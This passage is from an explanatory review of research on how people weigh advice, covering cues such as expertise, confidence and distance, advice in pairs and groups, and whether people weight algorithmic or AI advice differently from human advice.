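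In a follow-up with 46 people, the advisor changed on every question, and participants knew only whether the advisor belonged to a trustworthy group or to one in which some members might mislead them. The weight on advice was 0.55 for the trustworthy group and 0.44 for the other, though the evidence for this difference fell just short of the threshold Jaquiery had set. Two further experiments tested whether people trust advisors more once they know how those advisors express confidence. Neither found evidence that they do, which Jaquiery thinks may be because of the experiments' designs.

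In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan also found that people respond to an advisor's motives. Pairs of players answered the same questions online, one after the other. When the players had an incentive to compete, dishonest advice became more attractive, and the other player's information had less influence.

These experiments show that people take less advice when warned about the advisor. They don't show that the same suspicion causes discounting without a warning, which Jaquiery acknowledges is speculation. Participants probably gave too little weight even to the supposedly honest advisor in the first experiment. Their initial estimates were off by 19 years on average and the advice by about 8, so if those errors were independent, the best weight for the advice was around 0.85. However, nobody told participants how accurate the advice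 was.

Jaquiery's argument is a good defence against the claim that discounting advice is simply irrational. A habit that costs people a little money in an experiment could protect them from worse losses elsewhere, and an hour in a laboratory is unlikely to change it. But the simulated agents needed to discount all advice equally because they couldn't tell their advisors apart. Jaquiery's own experiments show that people can tell advisors apart, so they could distrust only those who deserve it. *Context of advice* mentions a 2011 study in which long-term dance partners estimated how professionals had scored their dancing. They discounted each other's estimates as much as strangers usually do, though they had little reason to suspect each other of giving deliberately misleading advice.

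Prudence also doesn't explain why people give eight opinions the same total weight as two. One hostile advisor can do much less harm among eight than alone, so a cautious judge should rely more on a larger group. *Context of advice* acknowledges that giving both groups the same weight is much harder to justify than favouring one's own opinion over a single piece of advice.

### Which explanations fit together

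The evidence best supports a combination of explanations. People seem to start with a preference for whatever estimate they believe is their own, then adjust that preference according to their reasons, their confidence and what they know about the advisor. The best evidence for the starting preference is that, when the labels were swapped, people favoured a figure they had never given, which neither their original reasons nor their original number can explain. The experiments on generating reasons and on the advisor's view are the best evidence for the adjustments. Prudence is compatible with this account because it may explain where the preference comes from.

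Anchoring on a stated number is the weakest explanation, because full-view students discounted advice just as much when nobody had asked them for a number. Belief in one's own superiority and neglect of the advisor's viewpoint can each explain only part of the discounting, since it remained after Soll and Mannes allowed for the first and Kumar and colleagues addressed the second. If this combination is right, the house buyer's friend can get her to give his estimate more weight by explaining it or by pointing out what he knows about the street, but she will probably still lean toward her own.

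## What makes a judge give an advisor more weight

The house buyer can't observe how accurate her friend is, but she knows that he has lived on the street for years, that his last estimate was close, that he sounds sure of himself, and that his figure is far from hers. Judges rely on cues like these to decide how much weight an advisor deserves. A cue improves their estimates only if it is related to accuracy, and some of the most persuasive cues are only weakly related to it.

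### Expertise and track record

Stated expertise is the most direct cue, and judges rightly give more weight to advisors presented as more expert. In Bailey and colleagues' pooled results, judges gave more weight to advisors described as good, and Harvey and Fischer's judges took more advice from advisors more experienced than themselves. Highly competent advisors typically get a weight of about 0.5.

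A weight of 0.5 is better than the usual 0.3, but it is still too low for a real expert. If an independent advisor's typical error is half the judge's, the best weight is 0.8, and raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 gains only about three fifths of the accuracy that raising it to 0.8 would.

Judges who receive feedback can also learn from an advisor's track record. Yaniv and Kleinberger measured how people weighted advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Advisors quickly gained reputations, but people revised these asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Yaniv and Kleinberger relate this to the negativity effect, the tendency for bad information about a person to count more than good information.

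A judge can reasonably lose more trust in an advisor after a bad estimate than she gains after a good one. Suppose a good advisor's estimates of house prices are off by more than £50,000 5 percent of the time, and a poor advisor's are off by that much 40 percent of the time. A buyer thinks the friend advising her is equally likely to be either. After one such miss, the probability that he is a good advisor falls from 50 to 11 percent. After one estimate within £50,000, it rises only from 50 to 61 percent. After a miss, he needs five estimates in a row within £50,000 to bring the probability back above 50 percent.

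Both kinds of advisor are usually within £50,000, so a big miss distinguishes them much better than an acceptable estimate does. If good advisors missed on 30 percent of houses instead of 5, one miss should lower the probability that the advisor is good only to 43 percent. People overreact when they drop an advisor after one bad estimate in a field where good advisors often make them. Judges can also trust an advisor too much, by assuming the advisor is an expert before seeing any predictions and then following inaccurate advice.

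Without feedback, people can assess an advisor by how often he agrees with them, especially on questions where they feel sure. This works if the judge and advisor make their mistakes independently. Suppose a judge answers 70 percent of two-option questions correctly. An independent advisor who is right 80 percent of the time will agree with her on 62 percent of questions, and one who is right 60 percent of the time will agree on 54 percent, so she can tell which advisor is better without learning the correct answers.

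But an advisor who reads the same newspaper she does might be right 70 percent of the time and agree with her on 90 percent of questions. If she judges advisors by agreement, she will rate him the best of the three, though he is less accurate than the first and repeats most of her mistakes.

### Confidence and trust

Expressed confidence is a much less reliable cue than expertise. Wesson's students followed the confident friend far more often than the doubtful one, though each was right half the time. *Trust is a two way street*, an article on what makes advisors persuasive, describes the relation between confidence and accuracy as weak to nonexistent. People follow confident advisors even when those advisors exaggerate their confidence to influence them.

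In one set of experiments, people made less effort to find out how accurate an advisor was when the advisor was confident, and they were less interested in buying data on the advisor's past performance. Overconfident advisors can therefore keep their influence for a long time.

An advisor can express uncertainty by giving a range, such as £280,000 to £320,000, instead of a single figure. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe the literature as mixed on whether this makes people more or less likely to follow the advice. They also point out that advisors tend to be overconfident, and people's ranges are generally too narrow. A buyer who takes her friend's range at face value may still overestimate his accuracy.

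The effects of a judge's trust and an advisor's confidence are hard to separate. Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) found that judges who trusted their advisors were more likely to take the advice and were more confident after using it. Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) compared five possible influences on whether a judge's answer matched an expert advisor's: the judge's trust, the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy, whether the two already knew each other, and whether the judge could set the advisor's pay. Trust and confidence were both correlated with matching. In a stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction, only the advisor's confidence was significant.

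This doesn't show that trust is unimportant. If judges trust confident advisors more, trust and confidence overlap heavily as predictors, and a stepwise regression may keep one and drop the other. The result for accuracy is more worrying, because judges who could recognise accurate advisors should have matched them more often. Bonaccio notes in *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making* that researchers had studied expertise, confidence, intentions and the presence of other advisors separately. Separate experiments can show that each cue has an effect, but they can't easily show which cue people follow when they conflict, such as when the least expert advisor sounds the most confident.

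### How far the advice is from the judge's estimate

In two experiments published in 2004, Yaniv found that people gave the most weight to advice close to their own estimates and the least to advice far away. But he grouped the advice into near, intermediate and far, which would have hidden any differences in how people weighted the nearest pieces of advice.

*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) varied the gap between the advice and the judge's initial estimate in small steps. In the first of its six experiments, 27 students each estimated 60 airline distances between European capitals. A computer produced the advice by raising or lowering each student's estimate by 5 to 75 percent, but the students thought it came from someone who had ranked seventh out of 100 people on the task.

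When the advice was only 5 percent away, students kept their own estimate about 80 percent of the time. They did so far less often at 20 percent, and the rate was fairly stable from there to 75 percent, so the weight of advice rose steeply with distance and then declined slowly. Based on the coefficients Schultze and colleagues report, it rose by about 0.2 between distances of 5 and 50 percent and fell by no more than about 0.03 between 50 and 75 percent. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that people give near advice little weight than that they give far advice little weight. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in foods, produced a similar curve.

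Other studies support the same general shape. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* reports a curve, although other cues in the situation altered it. Moussaïd and colleagues (2013) found that people revised their initial estimates strongly when the advice differed from them by 30 to 110 percent, and that advice had less influence when the difference was larger.

In the first experiment in *Seeking advice*, 35 students gave a weight of 0.05 to advice about 31 calories from their own estimate, and 0.17 to advice about 242 calories away. However, the effect of distance reversed when outliers were included, which can happen when small gaps produce enormous ratios.

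Schultze and colleagues explain why judges neglect advice close to their own estimates by what they call a region of practical equivalence. A student who estimates 1,000 kilometres may regard 1,050 as the same answer and see no reason to change hers. She still uses the advice, because it makes her more confident. In their first experiment, confidence rose most after near advice, and the increase disappeared once the advice was about 35 to 40 percent away from the judge's estimate.

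They compared two explanations of how people respond to distant advice. Social judgment theory, which comes from research on attitudes, predicts that people move less in absolute terms toward a very distant opinion than toward a moderately distant one. A simple stimulus-response model predicts that they move more as the distance grows, though perhaps by smaller and smaller steps. The students moved more as the distance grew, which fits the second explanation better. For example, the house buyer might go from 200 to 230 when her friend says 300, and to 240 when he says 350. The weight she gives his advice falls from 0.30 to 0.27, but her offer changes more.

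We can't tell from these experiments whether judges would have been more accurate if they had ignored how far the advice was from their own estimates, because the computer based the advice on the students' estimates instead of the true answers. In general, ignoring advice that is close to a judge's own estimate makes little difference to the final estimate. If the buyer says 200 and her friend says 210, averaging the two would move her estimate by only 5.

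Discounting advice because it is far from the judge's own estimate is harder to justify. If errors follow a bell curve and the judge knows how large they tend to be, the best weight is the same at every distance. Distant advice deserves less weight if advisors sometimes make wild mistakes and the judge rarely does. But a large gap can also mean that the judge made the mistake, and then discounting the advice would keep her from correcting it.

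### Advice the judge knows is useless

People can give too much weight to worthless advice, even though they tend to discount good advice. In four experiments published in 2017, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that judges moved toward advice even when the experimenters had told them it was useless. They attribute this to judges anchoring on the advisor's number instead of their own, which shifts their estimates toward the advice even if they don't intend to use it.

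The effect may be small. In the German rainfall experiment, an advisor known to be guessing got a weight of only 0.08, and some of that may be noise. But a small weight on very inaccurate advice can do more harm than a moderate weight on mediocre advice. If the judge's typical error is 10 and the advice is typically off by 100, giving it a weight of 0.08 raises her error to 12.2, assuming the errors are independent.

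This finding complicates the recommendation to be more open to other people's opinions. Someone who always gives advice a weight of 0.3 would benefit from giving experts more weight and people who are guessing less. If she gave everyone more weight, she would make better use of expert advice, but bad estimates would also mislead her more. She may do better not to look at advice she knows is useless, since she can't be sure she'll ignore it once she has seen it.

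### Confident judges and difficult tasks

A judge who feels sure of her own estimate sees less to gain from someone else's. Giving advice less weight helps her if she is usually right when she feels sure. But a sense of power can make her more confident without making her more accurate. See and colleagues (2011) found that people who felt more powerful took less advice, partly because they were more confident. In one of their experiments, the more powerful participants' final answers were also less accurate.

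Difficult tasks lower people's confidence. In a 2007 paper, Francesca Gino and Don Moore tested how this affects the weight people give advice. In one experiment, 61 participants, mostly university students, had to obtain advice, while participants in the other could choose whether to, according to LeCompte, who writes about investment research. The advice came from other participants who were generally no better informed, so the best strategy was to average it with one's own opinion. Gino and Moore found that people gave advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones.

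A judge probably notices that a hard question makes her own answer unreliable, but forgets that the question is just as hard for her advisor. Suppose both people have a typical error of 5 on an easy question and 20 on a hard one, and their errors are independent. The best weight on the advice is 0.5 in both cases. If the judge uses 0.3 on the easy question and 0.7 on the hard one, her typical errors are 3.8 and 15.2, about 8 percent larger than the 3.5 and 14.1 she would get by averaging.

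Outside the laboratory, people often take hard questions to someone who finds them easier, such as a doctor, mechanic or lawyer, and they are right to give that advice a lot of weight. This may be how they learn to rely more on advice when a question is hard. The habit is a mistake when the advisor is a fellow student who is also guessing.

### Advice that people seek, pay for or don't expect

Most laboratory judges get advice whether they want it or not. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) found that 69 percent of the 143 articles it reviewed covered how people use advice, while only 29 percent covered how they seek or provide it. The studies of seeking suggest that people look for advice when they are uncertain. Managers ask for more advice under greater uncertainty, and laboratory participants ask more often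 on difficult tasks.

Judges are less sensible when choosing an advisor. In one experiment that Kämmer and colleagues review, participants said they would choose mainly on competence, but they were more likely to approach advisors who had expressed positive feelings toward them than advisors who were merely competent or experienced. Someone who chooses an advisor for being pleasant may use the advice well and still end up with a worse answer.

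In the later experiments in *Seeking advice*, participants could see as many opinions as they liked about the calories in a dish before revising their estimates. In the second experiment, where the advisors largely agreed, participants looked at an average of 7.3 opinions when the advice was close to their own estimate and 8.8 when it was distant. This suggests they wanted new information more than reassurance. They gave the average opinion a weight of 0.14 when it was close and 0.40 when it was distant, and the weight rose with the number of opinions they saw.

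The total weight people gave to advice did not rise nearly enough to match the number of opinions they saw. Someone who weights nine other opinions and her own equally would give the nine a total weight of 0.9. In the first experiment, participants who received a single piece of distant advice fell short of equal weighting by 0.33. In the second, they fell short by 0.39 when the advice was distant. In the third, where the opinions varied more, they looked at nearly 11 opinions when the advice was distant and fell short by 0.64. People are evidently willing to leave much of the information unused even after taking the trouble to collect it.

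Paying for advice makes people give it more weight, although Gino found in 2008 that participants were less likely to ask for advice when they had to pay. One likely reason for the extra weight is the sunk cost effect, in which people try to justify money they have already spent. If price is unrelated to quality, the extra weight helps only when the advisor happens to be good, because it can then offset people's usual tendency to discount advice. With a poor advisor, it adds to the error.

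Expecting advice seems to have very little effect on how much weight people give it. Judges in a standard trial know that advice is coming, so they might give a careless initial estimate and then abandon it easily. Psychologists tested this possibility in five experiments. In the third, 119 people learned before each estimate that they had either an 80 or a 20 percent chance of receiving advice. They gave advice about 0.05 less weight when it had been unlikely. The difference was about 0.02 in a similar experiment with 297 people.

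Three other experiments gave separate groups different expectations about whether they would receive advice. None found an overall difference in the weight people gave it, even though the largest had 1,111 participants. Expecting advice also did not clearly change how much accuracy people gained from it in any of the experiments that tested this. The expectation of advice in the standard trial therefore probably doesn't exaggerate the weight of advice by much.

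### Pairs as judges

In 2012 Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller found that people working in pairs gave advice less weight than people working alone, because the pairs were more confident in their initial estimates. Those estimates were not significantly more accurate than the individuals', so Minson and Mueller concluded that groups are too resistant to advice.

Two people who combine their opinions can have good reason to give an advisor less weight than one person would. If everyone is equally accurate and makes independent errors, each opinion should count equally, so the pair should give the advisor a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for a person judging alone.

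*Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2019) tested whether pairs take less advice than individuals only when a second person makes the initial estimate more accurate. In the first study, 299 students answered 15 questions, alone or in pairs. Nine questions came from the 2012 study and asked for percentages. Three more were chosen because people were about equally likely to guess too high or too low, so two people's errors would tend to cancel out. On the last three, nearly everyone erred in the same direction, so a second person would add little.

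| Questions | Two random estimates on opposite sides of the truth | Weight given by individuals | Weight given by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages from the 2012 study | 9% | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Little shared bias | 49% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Strong shared bias | 1% | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Pairs gave advice roughly two thirds as much weight as individuals did on all three kinds of question. This proportion is right when the partners' errors are independent, but too low when they mostly share the same error. The pairs seem to have assumed that two people judge better than one, without considering whether the second person had added anything. Partners also had little chance to contribute independently, because they discussed each question immediately instead of first writing down separate answers.

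The students did not apply the same idea to their advisors. They knew whether their advice came from an individual or a pair, but this made no significant difference to the weight they gave it. An individual should give a pair's advice a weight of 0.67 if everyone's errors are independent and equally large. People appear to take account of a second person on their own side but overlook a second advisor.

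### Agreement and overconfidence

Several advisors who agree are persuasive, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they share information. If three friends all tell the buyer that a house is worth £300,000 because they saw that figure on the same property website, she has only one independent estimate. Correlated errors reduce the effective number of advisors, and she can't detect this from the estimates alone, because good independent advisors also tend to agree.

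In a 2009 study by Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, judges received three opinions, drawn either at random from earlier participants or from those whose estimates were closest to the judge's own. Selecting opinions for similarity made them more consistent but less informative. Judges who saw the similar opinions were much more likely to keep their initial estimates. They gained less accuracy but more confidence than judges who saw random opinions.

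The selected opinions agreed with one another and with the judge, so either kind of agreement could have raised her confidence. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, added a group whose advisors agreed with one another but were far from the judge's estimate. They confirmed that the gain in accuracy depended on whether the advisors were independent, but found that confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to the judge's estimate. The buyer would apparently be more reassured by friends whose figures are close to hers than by friends who agree on a different one.

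If the buyer doesn't know how accurate she and her friend are, agreement between their estimates suggests that both are fairly good. But if she did know, and their errors followed a bell curve, his estimate should raise her confidence by the same amount whether it was close to hers or far away. A distant estimate would move her best guess more, but the combined estimate would be just as accurate on average. People who gain confidence only when others agree with them often overestimate how informative agreement is.

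Soll and colleagues found that agreement from a high-quality advisor raised confidence while barely changing the best guess, which can make overconfidence worse. If the buyer's typical error is £20,000 but she thinks it is £15,000, the price ranges she is 80 percent sure of will contain the selling price only 66 percent of the time. Her friend is as accurate as she is, and she overrates him to the same degree. When he gives the same estimate, she keeps hers and narrows her range by 29 percent, which is the right adjustment if his errors are independent of hers.

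If the two opinions are independent, her narrower ranges will still contain the price 66 percent of the time, so she is no more overconfident than before. But if both people rely on the same website and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second opinion reduces the typical error only from 20 to 17.9. Her ranges then contain the price just 55 percent of the time, although she is still 80 percent sure of each one.

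## Whether people weigh algorithms differently from humans

Suppose the house buyer gets her second estimate from a property website's algorithm instead of her friend. She can't ask the algorithm about the street or see how it reached its estimate, so the word "algorithm" may be her best clue to how good the estimate is. If she treats the word like any other cue of quality, she should give the advice more weight on tasks she thinks algorithms do well and less on tasks she thinks they do badly. Researchers call it algorithm appreciation when people give the same advice more weight if they believe it comes from an algorithm than if they believe it comes from a person, and algorithm aversion when they give it less.

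The formula for the optimal weight quantifies this prediction. Suppose the buyer's typical error is £20,000, she thinks her friend's is the same, and everyone's errors are independent. The middle row of the table then applies to both her friend and an equally good algorithm. In the last column, the buyer thinks her own squared error is a third of its true value.

| Algorithm's typical error, in her opinion | Weight if she judges herself correctly | Weight if she overrates herself |
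|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| £20,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| £40,000 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

A buyer who overrates herself gives her friend's estimate a weight of 0.25. She gives the algorithm's estimate 0.57 if she thinks its errors are half the size of her friend's, and 0.08 if she thinks they are twice the size, so she can show algorithm appreciation on one task and algorithm aversion on another. But even when she rightly believes that the algorithm is more accurate than both of them, she gives it 0.57 when its accuracy warrants 0.80. People can therefore be expected to underweight advice even from algorithms they consider better than themselves.

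### From aversion to appreciation

The belief that people distrust algorithms predates the experiments on it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace it to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who described experts' scepticism on hearing that algorithms predicted better than they did. Other researchers told similar stories for decades. When some of them later ran experiments, the results were mixed. People relied more on friends than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and people who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. But people working on logic problems agreed with an argument more when they thought it came from an "expert system" than from a human.

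*The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods on forecast adjustments* (Önkal and colleagues, 2009) reports a judge-advisor experiment in which participants forecast share prices, received advice and revised their forecasts. They moved further toward the same advice when they thought it came from a financial expert than when they thought it came from a statistical method.

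Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper of that name. Participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and a human's (either their own or another participant's). Some first saw how the algorithm, the human, or both had performed, while control groups saw neither. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it less often, although it was more accurate on average. They were more tolerant of human mistakes than of the algorithm's. The control groups either preferred the algorithm or had no preference. Logg and colleagues complain that later authors cite the paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, when Dietvorst and colleagues had claimed only that seeing an algorithm err makes people less willing to use it.

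People are right, up to a point, to trust an algorithm less after it errs. Suppose the buyer's typical error is £40,000 and she expects the algorithm's to be £5,000, which would justify giving its estimate a weight of 0.98. If she learns that its typical error is £20,000, she should lower the weight to 0.80. But she should still choose the algorithm over herself, which many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants failed to do.

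Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the algorithm perform. In each of their first experiments, everyone received the same advice, and only its stated source differed. The advice was the average of many earlier participants' estimates. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully say that the advice came from people or from an algorithm.

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight of advice from people | Weight of advice from an algorithm |
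|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A person's weight, in a later experiment | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Each time, participants gave advice 0.12 to 0.16 more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, even when they were predicting romantic attraction. In the first experiment, advice labelled this way also raised their confidence by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.5 points for advice from people. Logg and colleagues then asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

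These results seem to contradict those of Önkal and colleagues, who compared a statistical method with a financial expert, but Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with other participants, who had no special knowledge. Both results would follow if people treat the label as a cue of quality and rank an algorithm above an ordinary person but below an expert. The size of the effect also fits this explanation, because in the results that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people gave advisors described as good 0.16 more weight than those described as poor, about the same as the largest effect of the algorithm label.

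### Better advice and a larger shortfall

In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues varied the quality of the advice along with its label. Some participants received an estimate from one person, chosen at random from 314 people. The others received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314. Participants gave the person's estimate an average weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34.

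The best weight was 0.5 on average for the person's estimate and 314/315, or almost 1, for the algorithm's, which was the average of 314 people's estimates. The second figure holds even when errors are correlated, provided that the judge and the 314 others are equally accurate and every pair of them has the same error correlation, below 1. Participants therefore underweighted the person's advice by 0.26 and the algorithm's by 0.66, even though they showed algorithm appreciation.

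Overrating oneself can't explain such a large shortfall. If errors are independent, a judge who gives one other person's estimate a weight of 0.24 is acting as if that person's squared error were 3.2 times her own, and a judge who gives the algorithm a weight of 0.34 is acting as if its squared error were 1.9 times her own. So participants on average acted as if the algorithm's typical error were about 22 percent smaller than one person's, but averaging 314 independent estimates would make it 94 percent smaller. They seem to have recognised that the algorithm was better without realising how much better, which fits Larrick and Soll's finding that people underestimate the benefits of averaging.

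Experts were less receptive to advice than lay people. Logg and colleagues asked 301 people recruited online and 70 US national security professionals to estimate a person's weight and the probabilities of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The professionals' response looks more like a general reluctance to take advice than a distrust of algorithms.

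Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals' reluctance made them less accurate, since the online participants did better when the advice came from an algorithm. But accuracy on the forecasts depended on only three events, and the advice did badly on one of them. It gave a 12 percent chance that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. Across the three events, the advice had an average Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, of 0.68. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.50. Three events are too few to show whether professionals generally lose accuracy by ignoring such advice.

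### Choosing a source and revising after advice

Findings of aversion and appreciation conflict partly because they come from different tests. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose whose estimate to use, while Logg and colleagues mostly asked people to revise their own estimates after advice. Suppose the buyer's typical error is 10 and she judges everyone's accuracy correctly. She should always choose an independent algorithm's estimate over her own if its typical error is 9, and never if it is 11. But if she can blend the two estimates, the best weight on the algorithm's estimate only falls from 0.55 to 0.45. A small difference in perceived accuracy can therefore look like strong appreciation or aversion when people choose between estimates, but barely show when they revise their own.

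In the choice test, distrust of algorithms is also hard to distinguish from attachment to one's own opinion. Someone who picks their own estimate over an algorithm's might also have picked it over another person's. To separate the two, Logg and colleagues borrowed a task from Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers. In their version, 403 people chose which estimate would determine their bonus. The algorithm was picked by 88 percent of those choosing between it and another participant, but by 66 percent of those choosing between it and themselves.

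Both groups were equally confident in the algorithm, but participants were more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's. This suggests that the lower figure reflects people's confidence in themselves rather than their view of the algorithm. Participants chose before reading about the state or making an estimate, so they had no number of their own to defend. People who have already made an estimate may be more reluctant to hand the decision over.

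People also appear to rely on algorithms more when they choose a source than when they revise their own estimates. Basing the bonus entirely on the algorithm's estimate is like giving that estimate a weight of 1, so choosing it 66 percent of the time amounts to an average weight of 0.66. In the revision experiments, the average weight on the algorithm was between 0.34 and 0.50. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it shows why an experimenter can't infer how people will revise an estimate from how they choose a source.

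People's stated preferences are an even weaker guide to how they use advice. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (2023), Himmelstein and Budescu concluded that people's preference for one kind of advisor did not help predict whether or how they used the advice. A manager who says in a survey that she would rather hear from a person may move just as far toward a computer's forecast as toward a person's. Logg and Schlund (2024) proposed that the difference between hypothetical and real judgments explains why some studies find aversion to algorithms and others find appreciation.

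A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* also separates judging advice from acting on it, but found a different pattern. People generally preferred human advice when deciding whether to accept it, but showed no significant preference when only evaluating it. For example, they were more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it, though they rated AI-generated plans just as highly. Accepting or refusing a plan is closer to choosing a source than to revising an estimate, so this result doesn't contradict the experiments in which people moved their estimates further toward an algorithm's.

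### What the meta-analyses add

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 found different average effects. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI. The average effect was a Cohen's d of −0.21, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, weights of advice had a standard deviation of about 0.36, so an effect of this size would lower the weight by about 0.08.

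The effect varies widely around the average. Zehnle and colleagues' results imply that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20 (a very strong aversion) to 0.78 (a strong appreciation). The effect depended on the domain, the research method and what the researchers called the AI. The designer of a new system can therefore predict very little from the average about how people will respond to it.

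*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to predict whether people will prefer AI or humans. It covers 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 people. Coders rated whether people see AI as more capable than humans at each task and whether the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI where it seemed more capable and the task needed no personalisation, with an average effect of 0.27. In the other settings they preferred humans, with an average effect of −0.50. MIT Sloan's examples of tasks on which people prefer AI include predicting a product's sales and estimating when an artist made a painting.

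The judge-advisor model would call perceived capability a cue of quality, so this half of the framework supports the prediction. The need for personalisation is harder to fit into the model. A patient may think software diagnoses the average person well but overlooks what is unusual about her, which would be a belief about accuracy. She may also simply want a person to listen to her, and the model has no term for that preference.

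These meta-analyses give only indirect evidence about the weight of advice. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* distinguishes behaviour from attitudes, but the studies of behaviour need not ask participants to make an initial estimate and then revise it. In *Meta-analysis*, a call for data posted by the European Association of Social Psychology, researchers propose to estimate the weight of advice directly for algorithms and compare it with the weight for humans.

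### Two AI advisors at once

A worker may receive a forecast from her employer's software and then ask a chatbot for a second opinion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) imitated this situation in an online game with 69 participants in a university course. The participants played city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of grant applications, saw advice and then forecast again. The researchers wrote all the recommendations in advance and attributed them to an "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" or a human expert.

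When participants saw advice from both AIs, a regression gave these weights:

final = 0.35 × initial + 0.37 × enterprise AI + 0.28 × personal AI

These are close to 0.33 each, the right weights for three equally accurate, independent forecasts. The split between the two AIs is uncertain, since including five more participants changed the weights to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Near-equal weights would be a mistake if the two AIs shared errors, as language models often do.

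In other rounds participants saw only one source, and Liu and Sinchaisri calculated the weights in two ways:

| Only advisor | Weight from regression | Average of individual ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI ranks first in the regression but behind the human expert, who ranks first, on the average ratio. The order reverses because the regression gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the initial forecast. Neither order is evidence about the effect of the labels, because each source advised on different tasks and everyone saw the tasks in the same sequence. None of the differences between the average ratios was statistically significant.

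The single-advisor rounds suggest that a second AI adds little to the total weight of advice. The two AIs together received a weight of 0.65, the same as the regression estimate for the enterprise AI alone. This resembles the earlier finding that people give human advisors about the same total weight however many there are, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differed.

A weight measured this way applies only when the judge sees the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri also made participants type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. They saw it in 51 percent of rounds when they had ten seconds to type four characters, and in 20 percent when they had eight seconds to type ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw it. A chatbot's influence on decisions therefore depends on both how often people see its advice and how much weight they then give it. If people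 give the advice a weight of 0.28 when they see it, but see it only half the time, its average weight is 0.14.

### The direction and size of a revision

Advice about house prices or grant applications can be a single number, but much of the advice people want from AI is more complicated. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Participants then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by AI and could change their own. Their bonus depended on the simulated performance of their final choice. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o produced the recommendations in spring 2024, but participants knew only that they came from an AI system.

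With eleven numbers to change, a participant can move toward the advice, away from it, or in a direction that has nothing to do with it. Choi and colleagues therefore extended the usual ratio. The gap is now a list of the differences between the recommended and initial shares, and the move is a list of the changes the participant made:

weight = sum of (gap × move) / sum of (gap × gap)

The sums run over the products. This is the formula for a regression slope through the origin, with products in place of trials. For a single number, it reduces to the ordinary ratio.

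Suppose a saver has 60 percent of her money in bonds, 40 percent in shares and none in property. An AI recommends 40 percent bonds and 60 percent shares, so the gaps are −20, 20 and 0. She finishes with 50 percent bonds, 40 percent shares and 10 percent property, so her moves are −10, 0 and 10. The weight is 200 / 800, or 0.25. She followed the advice to sell bonds, but used the money to buy property instead of shares.

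Choi and colleagues split this weight into two factors, the size of the revision and its directedness. Size is the straight-line distance between the saver's two portfolios divided by the distance from her first portfolio to the recommendation, which here is 0.5. Directedness is 1 if a revision points straight at the recommendation and 0 if it is unrelated, and here it is also 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.25. Another saver who moved a quarter of the way straight toward the recommendation would have the same weight without ignoring any of its details.

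In the experiment, 81 percent of participants revised their portfolios, and 95 percent of those moved toward the recommendation. Participants who revised had an average directedness of 0.65 and gave the advice an average weight of 0.51. Including the people who changed nothing lowers the average weight to 0.41, close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across ordinary judge-advisor experiments. The AI advisor thus received roughly the same weight as a typical human advisor. But the experiment had no human advisor, so it can't show whether the AI label made a difference.

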